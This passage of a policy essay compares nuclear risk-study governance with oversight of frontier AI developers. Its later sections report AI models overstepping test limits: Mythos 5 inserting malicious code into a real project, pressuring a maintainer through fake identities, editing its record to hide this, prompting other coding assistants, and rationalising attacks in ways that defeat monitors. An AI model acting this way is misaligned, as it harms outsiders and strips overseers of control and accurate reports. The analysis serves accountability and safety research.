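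A neighbour who wants to contest a PRA needs precise criticisms to join the proceeding, but the operator keeps most of the analysis and has to disclose it only after the board admits a contention. The NRC has procedures for giving potential parties early access to certain sensitive documents, but these help little if the operator never filed its fault trees.

### Why an IPE opened no hearing

Section 189a also covers licence transfers, rules about licensees' activities and some disputes over payments, but it does not mention requests for information such as the 1988 letter. The hearing right applied only if the agency went on to propose modifying, suspending or revoking a licence. Outsiders therefore had no proceeding to intervene in when a licensee submitted its study, or when the NRC staff decided that the study met the intent of the letter, since that decision left the licence unchanged.

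An outsider could still contest the contents of a risk study if they became relevant to a listed decision. For example, if an operator used its PRA to justify a licence amendment, outsiders could challenge the relevant numbers. However, since 1983 the NRC has been able to let an amendment take effect before the hearing if it finds no significant hazard. Licence renewal gives outsiders less opportunity to challenge a PRA, because the safety review concentrates on how the plant will manage ageing equipment. Outsiders have contested risk numbers in renewals mainly through the environmental analysis of ways to limit accident damage. Lyman (2016) praised one of the commissioners' rulings on this analysis in *Indian Point and a Victory for Sound Science at the NRC*. In July 2026, a federal court upheld the agency's generic approach to the analysis (Patel 2026, *Federal Court Upholds NRC’s Generic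 Severe-Accident Review for Nuclear Plant License Renewals*).

If the NRC had ordered a repair because of an IPE, an outsider would have gained little. In *Bellotti v. NRC* (1983), the attorney general of Massachusetts tried to join a case about an order requiring better management at the Pilgrim plant because he wanted stronger measures. The court allowed the NRC to limit the hearing to whether it should uphold the order, so he could not use the hearing to ask for them.

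The operators' voluntary repairs usually did not lead to a hearing either. At Kewaunee, a critic had no formal way to argue that changing the direction of the doors was inadequate protection against flooding.

Anyone can petition the NRC under 10 CFR 2.206 to modify, suspend or revoke a licence, but this route is weaker than a formal proceeding. The petitioner needs no standing but has no right to a hearing. NRC staff decide the request, and courts will seldom review a refusal. The agency's inspector general reported in 2017 that none of the 38 petitions filed in fiscal years 2013 to 2016 had led to an order. Critics therefore have little reason to expect much from a petition, although some of the 38 may have been weak, and the NRC can act on a concern without formally granting the petition.

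### The Indian Point hearings

One such request led to an unusually thorough public examination of a plant's PRA. In September 1979 the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) asked the NRC to shut two reactors at Indian Point, about 35 miles north of midtown Manhattan, and to decommission a third that was already idle. *Indian Point Special Proceeding* (Plaine, 1983), a memo from the NRC's top lawyer, says the agency's director of reactor regulation granted part of the petition and denied the rest in February 1980.

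The commissioners chose to hold a special hearing on whether the two reactors were safe enough to keep running. In what appears to be a marked-up draft of their order, the NRC stated that final judgment had to wait until all parties had examined the staff's evidence and presented their own. The commissioners asked how great the risk of a serious accident was, including accidents the plants were not designed to withstand, and how it compared with the risk at other plants. They appointed a licensing board to hold the hearings and make recommendations, but kept the decision for themselves.

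The reactors' owners, Con Edison and the Power Authority of the State of New York, relied on a PRA called the *Indian Point Probabilistic Safety Study*. Dennis Bley, one of its principal investigators, and other witnesses compared the plants' risk with that of other plants in testimony filed with the NRC. UCS and the New York Public Interest Research Group brought their own experts.

An NRC index of testimony from January 1983 shows two of the disputes. One was whether records of near-accidents at American reactors could be used to check the study's frequencies. Frank Rowsome of the NRC staff testified that the records gave no clear indication of the study's accuracy. The other concerned Brian Palenik and Jan Beyea's estimates of the harm from a large release. Roger Blond, also of the NRC staff, objected that it was hard to attach a probability to the estimates because they were not meant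 to represent the Indian Point reactors. The objection was serious because an estimate of deaths is of little use for judging risk without a frequency for the accident that causes them.

The two sides argued mostly about the inputs and how much the results could support, not about the method itself. Robert Weatherwax, a witness for the intervenors, testified that PRAs provided the best models for estimating risk.

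The hearings also discouraged some technical discussion. GAO, the audit office of Congress, summarised outside experts' criticisms of the study but did not evaluate the study authors' replies, partly because the owners were reluctant to supply them during the hearings. Engineers who might otherwise concede a point have good reason to stay quiet if an opposing lawyer will quote them.

The board sent in its recommendations on 24 October 1983 and did not recommend closing either reactor. Its chairman, James Gleason, dissented in part. The commissioners asked for comments on his dissent, and Con Edison (1984) was still submitting comments in August 1984, nearly five years after the petition. The owners argued that the record showed an extremely low risk, well within the range for other plants. NRC staff then offered to walk the commissioners through the PRA at a public meeting. The commission's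 chairman, Nunzio Palladino, said in the NRC transcript that this would help them understand the techniques and the uncertainty.

In May 1985 the commissioners decided that neither the shutdown the intervenors wanted nor further safety measures were warranted. The intervenors had still forced people who produced the study to defend it in public. UCS had no right to this hearing and needed the commissioners' permission for it. Because the commissioners could grant that permission, an operator could not count on avoiding a hearing.

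### Complaints from both sides, and the 2026 rule

Law firms that advise the nuclear industry have long complained about delay. Orrick's *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026) describes hearings as formal, slow and expensive, and often unconnected to material safety issues. The NRC aimed to complete the stage at which the board considers evidence in about nine months, but the average case took much longer.

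The NRC expects outsiders to request hearings in 15 cases a year, according to *The NRC Put a Clock on Reactor Hearings* (Gayed, 2026). The NRC estimated that under the old rules, applicants, outsiders and the agency itself together spent $59.9 million a year on such cases, or about $4 million per case. An applicant spent 3,925 hours on each case, almost half of the 8,100 hours that the NRC had once estimated for an entire IPE.

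Opponents of individual plants complain that the barriers are too high. The NRC estimates that boards grant about 60 percent of hearing requests. However, only about a third of cases reach an evidentiary hearing, and intervenors rarely win one. A local group called C-10 won in 2020, when a board added conditions for monitoring damaged concrete to the Seabrook plant's licence. Congress has barred the NRC from paying intervenors' expenses, so a group must find its own money for experts who can read a PRA.

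Congress and President Trump both told the NRC to speed up. Its March proposal, *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), would have required outsiders to present more of their evidence at the start. The NRC dropped that requirement from the final rule and kept the right of non-lawyers to represent themselves. The final rule sets three timetables and took effect on 3 December 2026 for newly announced cases.

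| Track | Typical cases | Time to request a hearing | Target for finishing, counted from the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | New reactors without an approved design | 60 days | 262 days |
| Focused | Most renewals and amendments | 45 days | 217 days |
| Expedited | Small increases in power | 30 days | 147 to 162 days |

The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the rule "preserves public participation", according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). The tests for standing and contentions are the same, but hearings will now normally start as soon as a board admits a contention, instead of after the staff finish their technical review, so intervenors may have to prepare their evidence without reading the staff's evaluation. The NRC has also abolished the file of documents that its staff had to provide. The neighbour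 with the generator objection would have 45 days, down from 60, to find the omission and recruit an engineer.

The NRC has made separate changes to mandatory hearings, which it must hold for some licences even if nobody objects. These used to come at the end of the licensing process, when the commissioners checked whether the staff's review was adequate. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026) explains that a new policy emphasises early public participation instead. The campaign group Three Mile Island Alert objects in *NRC guts mandatory sufficiency hearings for Reactor Licensing Effective June 8, 2026* that the hearing now comes 30 days after the NRC accepts an application for review, before there is a safety review to discuss. Exchange Monitor (2026) reported that a bill in Congress would abolish these hearings. If it passes, a reactor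 application will go to a hearing only if someone objects.

### What outsiders can do about an AI developer

No American law gives outsiders a comparable right against a frontier AI developer. California and New York leave enforcement of their transparency laws to their attorneys general. Europe offers more ways to raise concerns about a developer, but mostly to companies and experts.

| Route | Who can use it | What it offers |
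|---|---|---|
| California incident reports | Any member of the public | A way to tell the Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident |
| California whistleblower protection | Employees responsible for managing the most serious risks | Protection for reports to the authorities, the right to sue over retaliation, and an anonymous internal channel at large developers |
| EU complaint, Article 89 of the AI Act | "Downstream providers", which build products on another company's model | A reasoned complaint to the AI Office that the model's provider has broken the Act |
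| EU "qualified alert", Article 90 | The Commission's scientific panel of independent experts | A formal warning about a specific risk, after which the Commission may investigate |
| EU whistleblower protection | People who learn of a breach through their work | Protection from retaliation |

An Article 89 complaint somewhat resembles a contention, because the complaining company must set out the facts, the provision it thinks the provider broke, and its reasons. But a start-up that depends on a model may not want to accuse its supplier. The scientific panel is better placed because it has no commercial relationship to protect and can ask the Commission to demand documents from a provider. That would avoid the problem facing reactor intervenors, who need details to obtain a hearing but can get those details only through one.

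Employees can also know things that no outsider could find in a public report, such as how little time the testers had. Whistleblower laws protect employees who report a danger, but they do not give anyone the right to make the developer answer criticism in public.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability. The group argued that OpenAI's safety framework required extra safeguards at that level in case the model acted against the company's intentions, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI said that the wording was ambiguous, that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods, and that it was confident it had complied with the law.

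A licensing board would probably have admitted the group's complaint as a contention. The complaint was specific and relied on OpenAI's own documents. It was material because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks. The two sides also genuinely disagreed about what a passage meant, but there was no board to interpret it. The attorney general could investigate but had no duty to answer the group, and OpenAI could keep applying its own reading in the meantime.

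### Intervention without a licence

Intervention in a reactor licensing proceeding depends on a pending government decision. The applicant takes part because it needs a licence, and the board's ruling matters because the NRC can refuse or restrict that licence. An AI developer in California can release a model without anyone's permission, so a hearing about its risk study would have to influence some decision other than whether to license the model.

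Outsiders could contest a study when the regulator decides whether to accept it. NRC staff refused to accept eleven individual plant examinations until the operators revised them, so acceptance was not automatic, but outsiders had no formal part in the decision. An AI regulator could publish each submittal, invite objections and rule on the serious ones before accepting it. If an objection succeeded, the developer would have to repeat a test or correct its report. This remedy is much weaker than refusing a licence, but it addresses the study itself. In California, the regulator would need a new legal power to do this, because no agency there accepts or rejects these assessments.

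Standing would also have to work differently, because a 50-mile radius wouldn't identify the people a language model could harm. If a group used one to cut off a million customers, those customers could be almost anywhere. A regulator could ignore geography and judge objections only on their quality. Or it could limit formal objections to a fixed list of parties, such as state attorneys general, universities and recognised public-interest groups. That would be easier to manage, but it might exclude an engineer who was the only person to notice a mistake.

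Formal hearings are also slow compared with the pace of model releases. Even the NRC's fastest new track takes about five months, and OpenAI released two successors to GPT-5 in about four months. Full hearings would make sense only for the parts of a study that change slowly, such as which attacks the developer considered or how it interprets its own safety framework. Objections to the results for a particular model need a faster procedure.

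A public comment docket with a duty to reply could provide a formal way to contest a risk study. Federal agencies have a similar duty when they make rules. They must respond to significant comments, and a court may strike down a rule if they do not. An AI developer would have to reply, perhaps within 30 days, to any comment that was specific, supported by evidence and relevant to the study's result. The regulator would decide whether the reply was adequate and list unresolved objections in its comparison report.

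In the power-grid example, outside testers got usable help from Developer A's model in 6 of 40 attempts. Suppose the developer next reports 2 of 40 and credits better filters. A statistician who has seen only these four numbers could point out that the difference may be luck. If the filters made no difference and eight of the 80 attempts would have succeeded in either round, a random split would put two or fewer of them in the second round about 13 percent of the time. The developer could run a few hundred more attempts or withdraw its claim about the filters, and could do either without publishing an attack.

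AI can now write thousands of plausible comments in an afternoon, so the regulator would need to screen them. The NRC's tests for contentions would work well for this because they exclude general complaints without requiring the commenter to be a lawyer. The regulator could also group comments that make the same point and require one reply to each group.

A docket would not help with evidence the developer keeps confidential, so a state could create a public advocate with the right to read the full analysis and file objections on the public's behalf. California's utility regulation offers a model. Its Public Advocates Office represents customers, and the state can make utilities pay the costs of outside groups that contribute substantially to a decision. An advocate with a few technical staff could examine every submittal from five to ten developers. Volunteer groups would also no longer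 have to find money and experts again for each new case, work that exhausted reactor intervenors.

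## Checking the studies against real events

Events at a plant sometimes reveal a bad assumption in its risk study before a critic does. Core damage is too rare to test a study well. If a study predicts one accident in 20,000 years, 30 years without one fits that prediction, but it would also be unsurprising if the true rate were one in 500 years. The NRC therefore studies precursors, which are real events that removed some of the barriers against a severe accident without causing one.

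### From an event report to a probability

In 1978, a panel reviewing the 1975 Reactor Safety Study recommended that the NRC analyse accident precursors as they occurred. The NRC has run its Accident Sequence Precursor programme since 1979.

The programme depends on reports from operators. Operators must tell the NRC about an emergency within an hour and about most other urgent events within four or eight hours. They then have 60 days to send a written report, which the NRC normally publishes. They must also report conditions that could have stopped a safety system from working, even if the system was not needed at the time.

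NRC analysts screen these reports and run the serious ones through the agency's own standardised computer models of the plants, so differences between owners' methods, like those at Callaway and Wolf Creek, matter less.

The analysts treat whatever failed in the event as failed, but they give whatever worked its ordinary chance of failing, because it might not work next time. Suppose the imaginary plant with two emergency generators loses outside power and both generators start. No harm results, but the analysts still calculate how likely core damage was once the power had gone. This conditional core damage probability is 0.002 × 0.1, or 2 in 10,000.

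Small changes to the event make a large difference.

| Event at the imaginary plant | Calculation | Probability of core damage |
|---|---|---|
| Outside power fails with both generators ready | 0.002 × 0.1 | 2 in 10,000 |
| Outside power fails during routine maintenance on one generator | 0.02 × 0.1 | 2 in 1,000 |
| Outside power fails and one generator breaks down, for a reason the other may share | 0.1 × 0.1 | 1 in 100 |
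| One generator is unable to start for 30 days, but outside power stays on | 0.03 × 30/365 × (0.02 − 0.002) × 0.1 | 4.4 in a million |

A breakdown is worse than maintenance because its cause may also disable the other generator. Each generator fails with probability 0.02 and both fail with probability 0.002, so once one has broken down, the other fails with probability 0.002/0.02, or 0.1. The analysts calculate how much the 30-day fault, which affects only one generator, added to the plant's normal risk while it lasted.

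The NRC counts an event as a precursor if the probability of core damage, or the increase in that probability, is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000. Losing outside power during maintenance on a generator would be a significant precursor, and the 30-day fault would be a minor one.

Adding up these probabilities across the industry gives a rough check on the studies. If 100 plants like the imaginary one each lost outside power 0.03 times a year, the NRC would see about three such events a year, with a combined probability of 6 in 10,000. That is exactly 100 times the 6 in a million that the plant's study gave for this sequence. If the NRC saw nine events a year, the study would have underestimated grid failures by a factor of three. But the check would miss a mistake in the 0.1 for slow repairs, because the analysts would take that number from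 a model too.

The programme's first report, produced by Oak Ridge National Laboratory in 1982, shows how much depends on such numbers. The laboratory estimated about 2 to 4 severe accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, based on events between 1969 and 1979. The industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations argued that this was about 30 times too high. Myer Bender of the NRC, whom Lochbaum quotes, concluded from the dispute that the results depended too much on subjective judgement to be trusted as absolute measures of risk.

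### Davis-Besse in 2002

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a cavity about the size of an American football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle, and the acid had eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining, roughly three-eighths of an inch thick, was holding back water at about 150 times atmospheric pressure.

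The NRC's analysts estimated that the plant's condition had added 6 in 1,000 to its probability of core damage over the preceding year, six times the threshold for a significant precursor. At the imaginary plant, whose core damage frequency is 50 in a million a year, the same risk would take 120 years to build up. The NRC found no other significant precursor in the following two decades.

The lining never broke, so the analysts had to estimate how likely it was to break. They also included two other faults. Debris could have blocked the sump that supplies the emergency pumps after a leak, and it could have damaged the high-pressure pumps. A hole in the lid would have caused the kind of accident in which the plant needed both the sump and the high-pressure pumps.

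In 2000, Lochbaum had criticised PRAs for assuming that reactor vessels never fail and that old equipment fails no more often than new. Davis-Besse partly supports his criticism. He was mainly concerned that a brittle vessel would break open and drain faster than all the pumps could refill it, but the emergency systems at Davis-Besse were designed to cope with a smaller leak, as long as the sump stayed clear.

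The NRC's staff had wanted Davis-Besse to shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001. They did not know about the cavity, and they let the plant run until mid-February 2002, partly because a risk estimate led them to think the added risk was small.

### What other events revealed about the studies

Lochbaum also cited a February 2000 review of 20 recent events by the Idaho National Engineering and Environmental Laboratory. Human performance accounted on average for more than 90 percent of an event's effect on the plant's risk, but for only 5 to 8 percent of the risk in the PRAs.

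The two figures measure different things, so they do not show that the PRAs underestimated human error more than tenfold. The 5 to 8 percent is a share of the long-run risk from every accident sequence in a study, including many in which nobody makes a mistake. The 90 percent comes from 20 events in which something had already gone wrong, and human error is probably overrepresented in such events.

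The two figures are also based on different classifications of mistakes. Suppose every common-cause failure of the two generators happens because a mechanic makes the same mistake on both. These failures have a probability of 0.0016, which is 80 percent of the 0.002 total probability of a double failure. PRA analysts would usually count them as equipment failures, while an investigator of an actual event would attribute them to the mechanic's mistake.

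The Idaho review also found that the PRAs left out most of the human factors that mattered in the 20 events, a finding that does not depend on the percentages. In particular, the PRAs dealt poorly with mistakes that stay hidden until the equipment is needed, and with several failures at once. This is good evidence of a gap in the studies, but it does not show how much filling it would change their totals.

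PRA analysts deliberately left out design errors. The NRC's research director, Ashok Thadani, called this "a recognized weakness" at a briefing in January 1999. He argued that a plant either has a design problem or does not, so it is not a random event with a probability. Yet an NRC office had counted 3,540 design errors reported between 1985 and 1994, almost one a day across the industry. An analyst could have used that record to estimate how many plants had an undiscovered flaw, even without knowing which ones.

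Routine equipment statistics do not replace the study of individual events. NRC's *Assessment of RBPI Coverage* tests proposed performance indicators against models of individual plants. The indicators typically covered only about 40 percent of the items whose failure could raise core damage frequency by one in a million per year or more, and they did not explicitly cover human error. Many events that start accidents also happen too rarely for an indicator to show in time that a plant is getting worse.

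### What AI developers have to report

A precursor programme for AI would need a similar flow of reports. The table compares the reactor rules with three sets of rules for AI developers.

| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC | Accidents, and many failures that weaken a safety system without causing harm | 1 to 8 hours for urgent events; 60 days for a written report | NRC | Written reports are normally public |
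| California's SB 53 | Tampering with or theft of model weights that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control that causes death or injury; some cases in which a model deceives its developer | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority such as the police | Yearly anonymised summary, starting in 2027 |
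| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Nearly the same as California | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Yearly report by the office |
| EU Code of Practice | Death or serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; serious security breaches, including theft of weights | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No duty to publish |

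The deadlines for reporting AI incidents are short enough, but most of the reporting rules apply only after harm has occurred. California's deception rule comes closest to requiring reports of precursors, because it applies before anyone is hurt. However, it covers only cases where a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

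The public cannot yet learn much from the reports developers have filed under these rules, because no authority has had to publish a summary. The best public evidence from 2026 comes from voluntary disclosures.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The company found these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but missed a fourth, from January, which it found in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR. It then screened about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or greater severity.

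The missed incident shows a weakness in reporting deadlines that start when a developer discovers an incident. A developer that does not search its logs may never discover one, so the deadline may never start.

### The July 2026 test as a precursor

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed a more alarming case on 4 August. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) described it as part of a growing series of such disclosures.

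According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute gave seven models a cybersecurity challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data on a simulated network, and ran it 122 times. In ten runs, models took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project unrelated to the test. It created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also tried to get other people's AI coding assistants to run harmful instructions. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

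Probably none of the AI rules in the table would have required a report. Nobody died or was injured, no catastrophe followed, and the model deceived strangers rather than its developer. A rule like the NRC's would have been much more likely to cover the incident.

A reactor analyst would start by listing which barriers failed and which held.

| Barrier | What happened |
|---|---|
| The model's training to stay within its task | Failed in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs |
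| Explicit instructions not to target outsiders | Absent; AISI had not thought them clearly necessary |
| Anthropic's filters against cyber misuse | Switched off for the test |
| Limits on internet access | Absent; AISI had allowed access so that models could download tools |
| Live monitoring designed for the test | Absent |
| Network restrictions on the code-hosting site GitHub | Partly bypassed |
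| AISI's general security monitoring | Raised an alert on 28 July; the behaviour had begun on 25 July |
| The project's human maintainer | Held; refused the code |
| A member of the public who suspected the code | Held; opened it only in an isolated environment |
| The sandbox around AISI's other systems | Not tested; no model tried to break out |

The table distinguishes barriers that failed from barriers that someone had removed. AISI switches off the filters to measure the most a model can do, so the event can't show how well those filters work for ordinary customers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open internet access was also standard for AISI's cyber tests at the time, though AISI has since tightened that access.

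This happened partly because AISI had set up the challenge wrongly in some runs, and the model believed it could not succeed without going beyond the intended limits. But AISI found that models also broke those limits in some runs where they had everything they needed.

### Whether Anthropic had foreseen it

In April 2026, before the test, Anthropic published a risk report on an earlier model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that the model could work around obstacles and restrictions, and judged the risk of significant harm from its misaligned actions to be "very low, but higher than for previous models", as quoted in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The company therefore knew about the general tendency, but this knowledge was much less specific than a prediction that a model would attack a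 stranger's software project.

There had also been a public warning about AI agents and maintainers. On its research blog, Anthropic (2026) described an autonomous agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used graphics library. When a maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. An analyst who knew of this case could have included pressure on a maintainer in an event tree. AISI admits that it did not expect models to use their internet access against real people.

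Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers Mythos 5, came out in August, too late to count as a prediction of the July event. It treats the company's internal use of models separately from external use, and argues that external use is less likely to lead to catastrophe. AISI's test doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the institute is an outside organisation but was using the model without the filters that protect the public.

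A verdict such as "very low" risk is hard to check against events, because a failed attack on one software project is compatible with almost any level of catastrophic risk. Events are a better test of the barriers that the verdict relies on. For example, nine bad runs out of 43 are strong evidence against a developer's assumption that training will keep a model from attacking outsiders, at least on difficult cybersecurity tasks.

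Someone other than the developer should make this comparison. METR reviewed part of the August report, but *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) explains that the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic could veto publication, although it made no redactions. AISI is giving METR the transcripts of the July test for a separate investigation, which is much closer to what the NRC's analysts do.

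### Why the event has no defensible probability

To calculate a conditional probability for the July test, an analyst would need an end state and the ordinary failure rate of each barrier that held. The end state could be a catastrophe as SB 53 defines it. The analyst would then have to estimate how often a maintainer would approve such code and how often approved code would lead to a catastrophe.

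Suppose one analyst thinks that half of maintainers would approve it and that one in ten approvals would end in catastrophe. The probability of catastrophe is then 0.5 × 0.1, or 5 in 100. Another analyst estimates 1 in 100 for approval and 1 in 1,000 for catastrophe after approval, which gives 1 in 100,000. On the NRC's scale, the first estimate is 50 times the threshold for a significant precursor, while the second would make the event a minor precursor. Neither analyst has data that would show which estimate is closer to the truth.

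NRC analysts also make judgements, and the dispute over the 1982 report shows how widely such judgements can differ. But the NRC now has standard plant models that operators and outside experts can criticise before an event occurs. For AI, analysts would choose the risk model after seeing the event, which would make it easy to arrive at the answer they expected.

Even the model's behaviour is hard to express as a rate. Nine of 43 runs is 21 percent, but the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages for other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

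AISI researchers then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the task.

| Developer | Model | Share of simulated runs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
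| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The 60 percent figure is not an estimate of how Mythos 5 behaves in ordinary use, because each simulation began with a summary of failed attempts at the challenge, which may encourage a model to try something more extreme. The low rates for newer Anthropic models are also ambiguous, because those models more often suspected a test of their alignment (whether they act as intended and respect limits). GPT-6 Astra usually stated in its reasoning that the results it received were fabricated, so it might behave differently on the real internet.

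### What counting barriers can still show

An analyst can compare barriers across events without estimating how often each fails. In the July test and the four earlier incidents that Anthropic disclosed, the models ran without their cyber filters and could reach the real internet. AISI allowed this access deliberately in the July test, but it was a mistake in the four earlier incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains the mistake for the three incidents known at the time. Because the same two barriers were missing all five times, there is a good case for fixing them whatever the probability of catastrophe.

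The maintainer and the suspicious member of the public, rather than AISI or Anthropic, stopped the worst attack in the July count. These two people had no part in the test, and a developer's risk study should not assume that strangers will always be so careful. AISI concluded that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow.

However, the number of barriers alone can mislead. An analyst could make a system look safer by splitting one barrier into three, so a regulator would have to define the list of barriers in advance. The barriers may also share a weakness. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often justified its attack with poor arguments that its targets were simulated, and they point out that such reasoning can also mislead automated monitors. In one of Anthropic's earlier incidents, the company's monitor would probably have missed the behaviour because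 the model's reasoning appeared to justify it. The same bad reasoning could therefore defeat both the model's training and the monitor, much as one batch of bad fuel can stop both generators.

Replaying an event gives some idea of how much a missing barrier would have helped. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed Mythos 5's work from the point where it was about to submit the malicious code, after editing the summary it used as a record of its earlier work. No real person was involved in the replays. When they added 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real outsider, the model continued its attack in every run they observed. When they also added a section with instructions not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs.

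An explicit prohibition therefore seems to have helped much more than evidence about the maintainer did. But the result of 3 out of 25 comes from a small sample, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 31 percent. The instruction was also in the model's summary of its work, and it might have more effect in the task prompt.

AISI has responded to the incident by tightening network controls, introducing live monitoring and checking that models can solve each task in the intended way. A regulator could require similar precautions from anyone who tests a frontier model without its filters. Testers would have to confirm beforehand that the internet connection is closed or, if the test needs it open, have a monitor that can stop the run.

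## Failure data: what reactor studies had and AI studies lack

Nobody could give a defensible probability for the July 2026 test of Mythos 5 because nobody had failure rates for the barriers involved. A reactor analyst can look up how often a diesel generator fails to start. But other numbers in a reactor study have much less evidence behind them, so reactor and AI studies differ in degree.

### Where reactor failure rates come from

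Most of a reactor's safety equipment stands idle, so plant staff start it regularly to check that it works. Each start has a clear result, and Idaho National Laboratory analyses the results for the NRC. *Enhanced Component Performance Study* (Ma, 2023) reports 282 failures in 105,430 attempts to start emergency diesel generators at American plants between 1998 and 2022, or about 1 in 370.

*Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events* (Ma, Wierman and Kvarfordt, 2021) gives similar counts for many other kinds of equipment. These examples cover 2006 to 2020.

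| Equipment and failure | Failures | Attempts | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standby electric pump does not start | 227 | 410,593 | 0.06% |
| Motor-operated valve does not open or close | 346 | 593,626 | 0.06% |
| Emergency diesel generator does not start | 136 | 61,363 | 0.22% |
| Standby steam-driven pump does not start | 105 | 22,512 | 0.53% |
| Gas turbine generator does not start | 21 | 419 | 7.0% |
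| Turbine bypass valve does not close | 0 | 2,367 | 0.02% |

The figures in the last column differ slightly from what simple division would give, mainly because the analysts allowed for differences between plants. For the valve with no failures, they in effect counted half a failure.

A generator that starts must also take on its load and keep running. By the laboratory's averages, a generator fails during an eight-hour emergency about 1.4 percent of the time and is out of service for testing or maintenance another 1.5 percent of the time. The 2 percent assumed for each generator at the imaginary plant is therefore about the right size.

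Even these counts involve some judgement. Ma counted a slow start as a failure only if it took more than 20 seconds, while most plants used a stricter limit, typically less than 10 seconds.

Tests account for more than 95 percent of the attempts, so the data may not show how well the generators do in an emergency. To check, Ma looked at cases between 2003 and 2022 in which a plant's safety equipment actually lost its normal power. The generators had no failures in 597 starts, where the average rate predicted 1.3. They failed once in 347 attempts to take on the load (1.1 predicted) and four times in 5,346 hours of further running (6.3 predicted). These results are reassuring, but 597 starts are too few to rule out an emergency failure rate twice as high as the rate in tests.

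### Adding a plant's own record

An industry average can be wrong for a particular plant. The four generators made by Worthington had 38 failures of all kinds, when the average predicted 12. But a single plant has too few failures for a reliable estimate, so analysts combine its record with the industry's using Bayes' rule, a formula for updating an estimate with new evidence.

The analyst first expresses the industry's experience as a number of failures, *a*, and a number of successes, *b*. This starting point is the prior. If the plant then has *f* failures in *n* attempts, the revised estimate is

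(a + f) / (a + b + n).

For generator starts, Ma and colleagues use a prior of 23.8 failures and about 10,700 successes, which is an average of 0.22 percent. Suppose the imaginary plant has had 3 failures in 500 starts, or 0.6 percent. The revised estimate is

(23.8 + 3) / (23.8 + 10,700 + 500) = 0.0024, or 0.24 percent.

The plant's poor record has hardly changed the estimate, because the prior counts for over 20 times as many starts. An analyst who suspects the plant is unusual could keep the prior's average but give the prior less weight, for example by treating it as half a failure in 227 starts. The estimate is then (0.5 + 3) / (227 + 500), or 0.48 percent. Ma uses such lightly weighted priors to estimate the failure rate for each year, so that a bad year still shows in that year's estimate.

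Both answers are legitimate, but one is twice the other. An operator that wanted a low figure could choose the heavy prior, so a submittal should state which prior the analyst used and why.

The prior matters even more when equipment rarely has to operate. American plants with one type of reactor have needed the safety valves on its main cooling circuit only four times since 1988, and in two of those cases a valve failed to close again. Ma and colleagues estimate the failure probability at 4.1 percent rather than 50 percent because their prior outweighs the four events. Their estimate is probably closer to the truth, but its accuracy depends mostly on how well the prior describes these valves.

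### How a shared cause defeats backups

Failure rates for single machines are not enough, because a common-cause failure can disable several at once. A simple way to allow for this is to assume that a fixed share of each machine's failures has a cause that also disables its twin. If each generator fails with probability *p* and the share is *s*, the probability that both fail is

s × p + ((1 − s) × p)².

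With *p* at 2 percent and no shared causes, both generators fail 0.04 percent of the time. If 5 percent of failures share a cause, both fail about 0.14 percent of the time (0.001 + 0.019²). Leaving out shared causes, as the Susquehanna analysts did, would make a double failure in this example look 3.4 times rarer than it is.

Shared causes of failure also change which backup is worth buying. The table compares adding a third diesel with adding a gas turbine that fails 7 percent of the time but shares no causes of failure with the diesels.

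| Emergency power | Probability that everything fails, no shared causes | Same, if 5% of diesel failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
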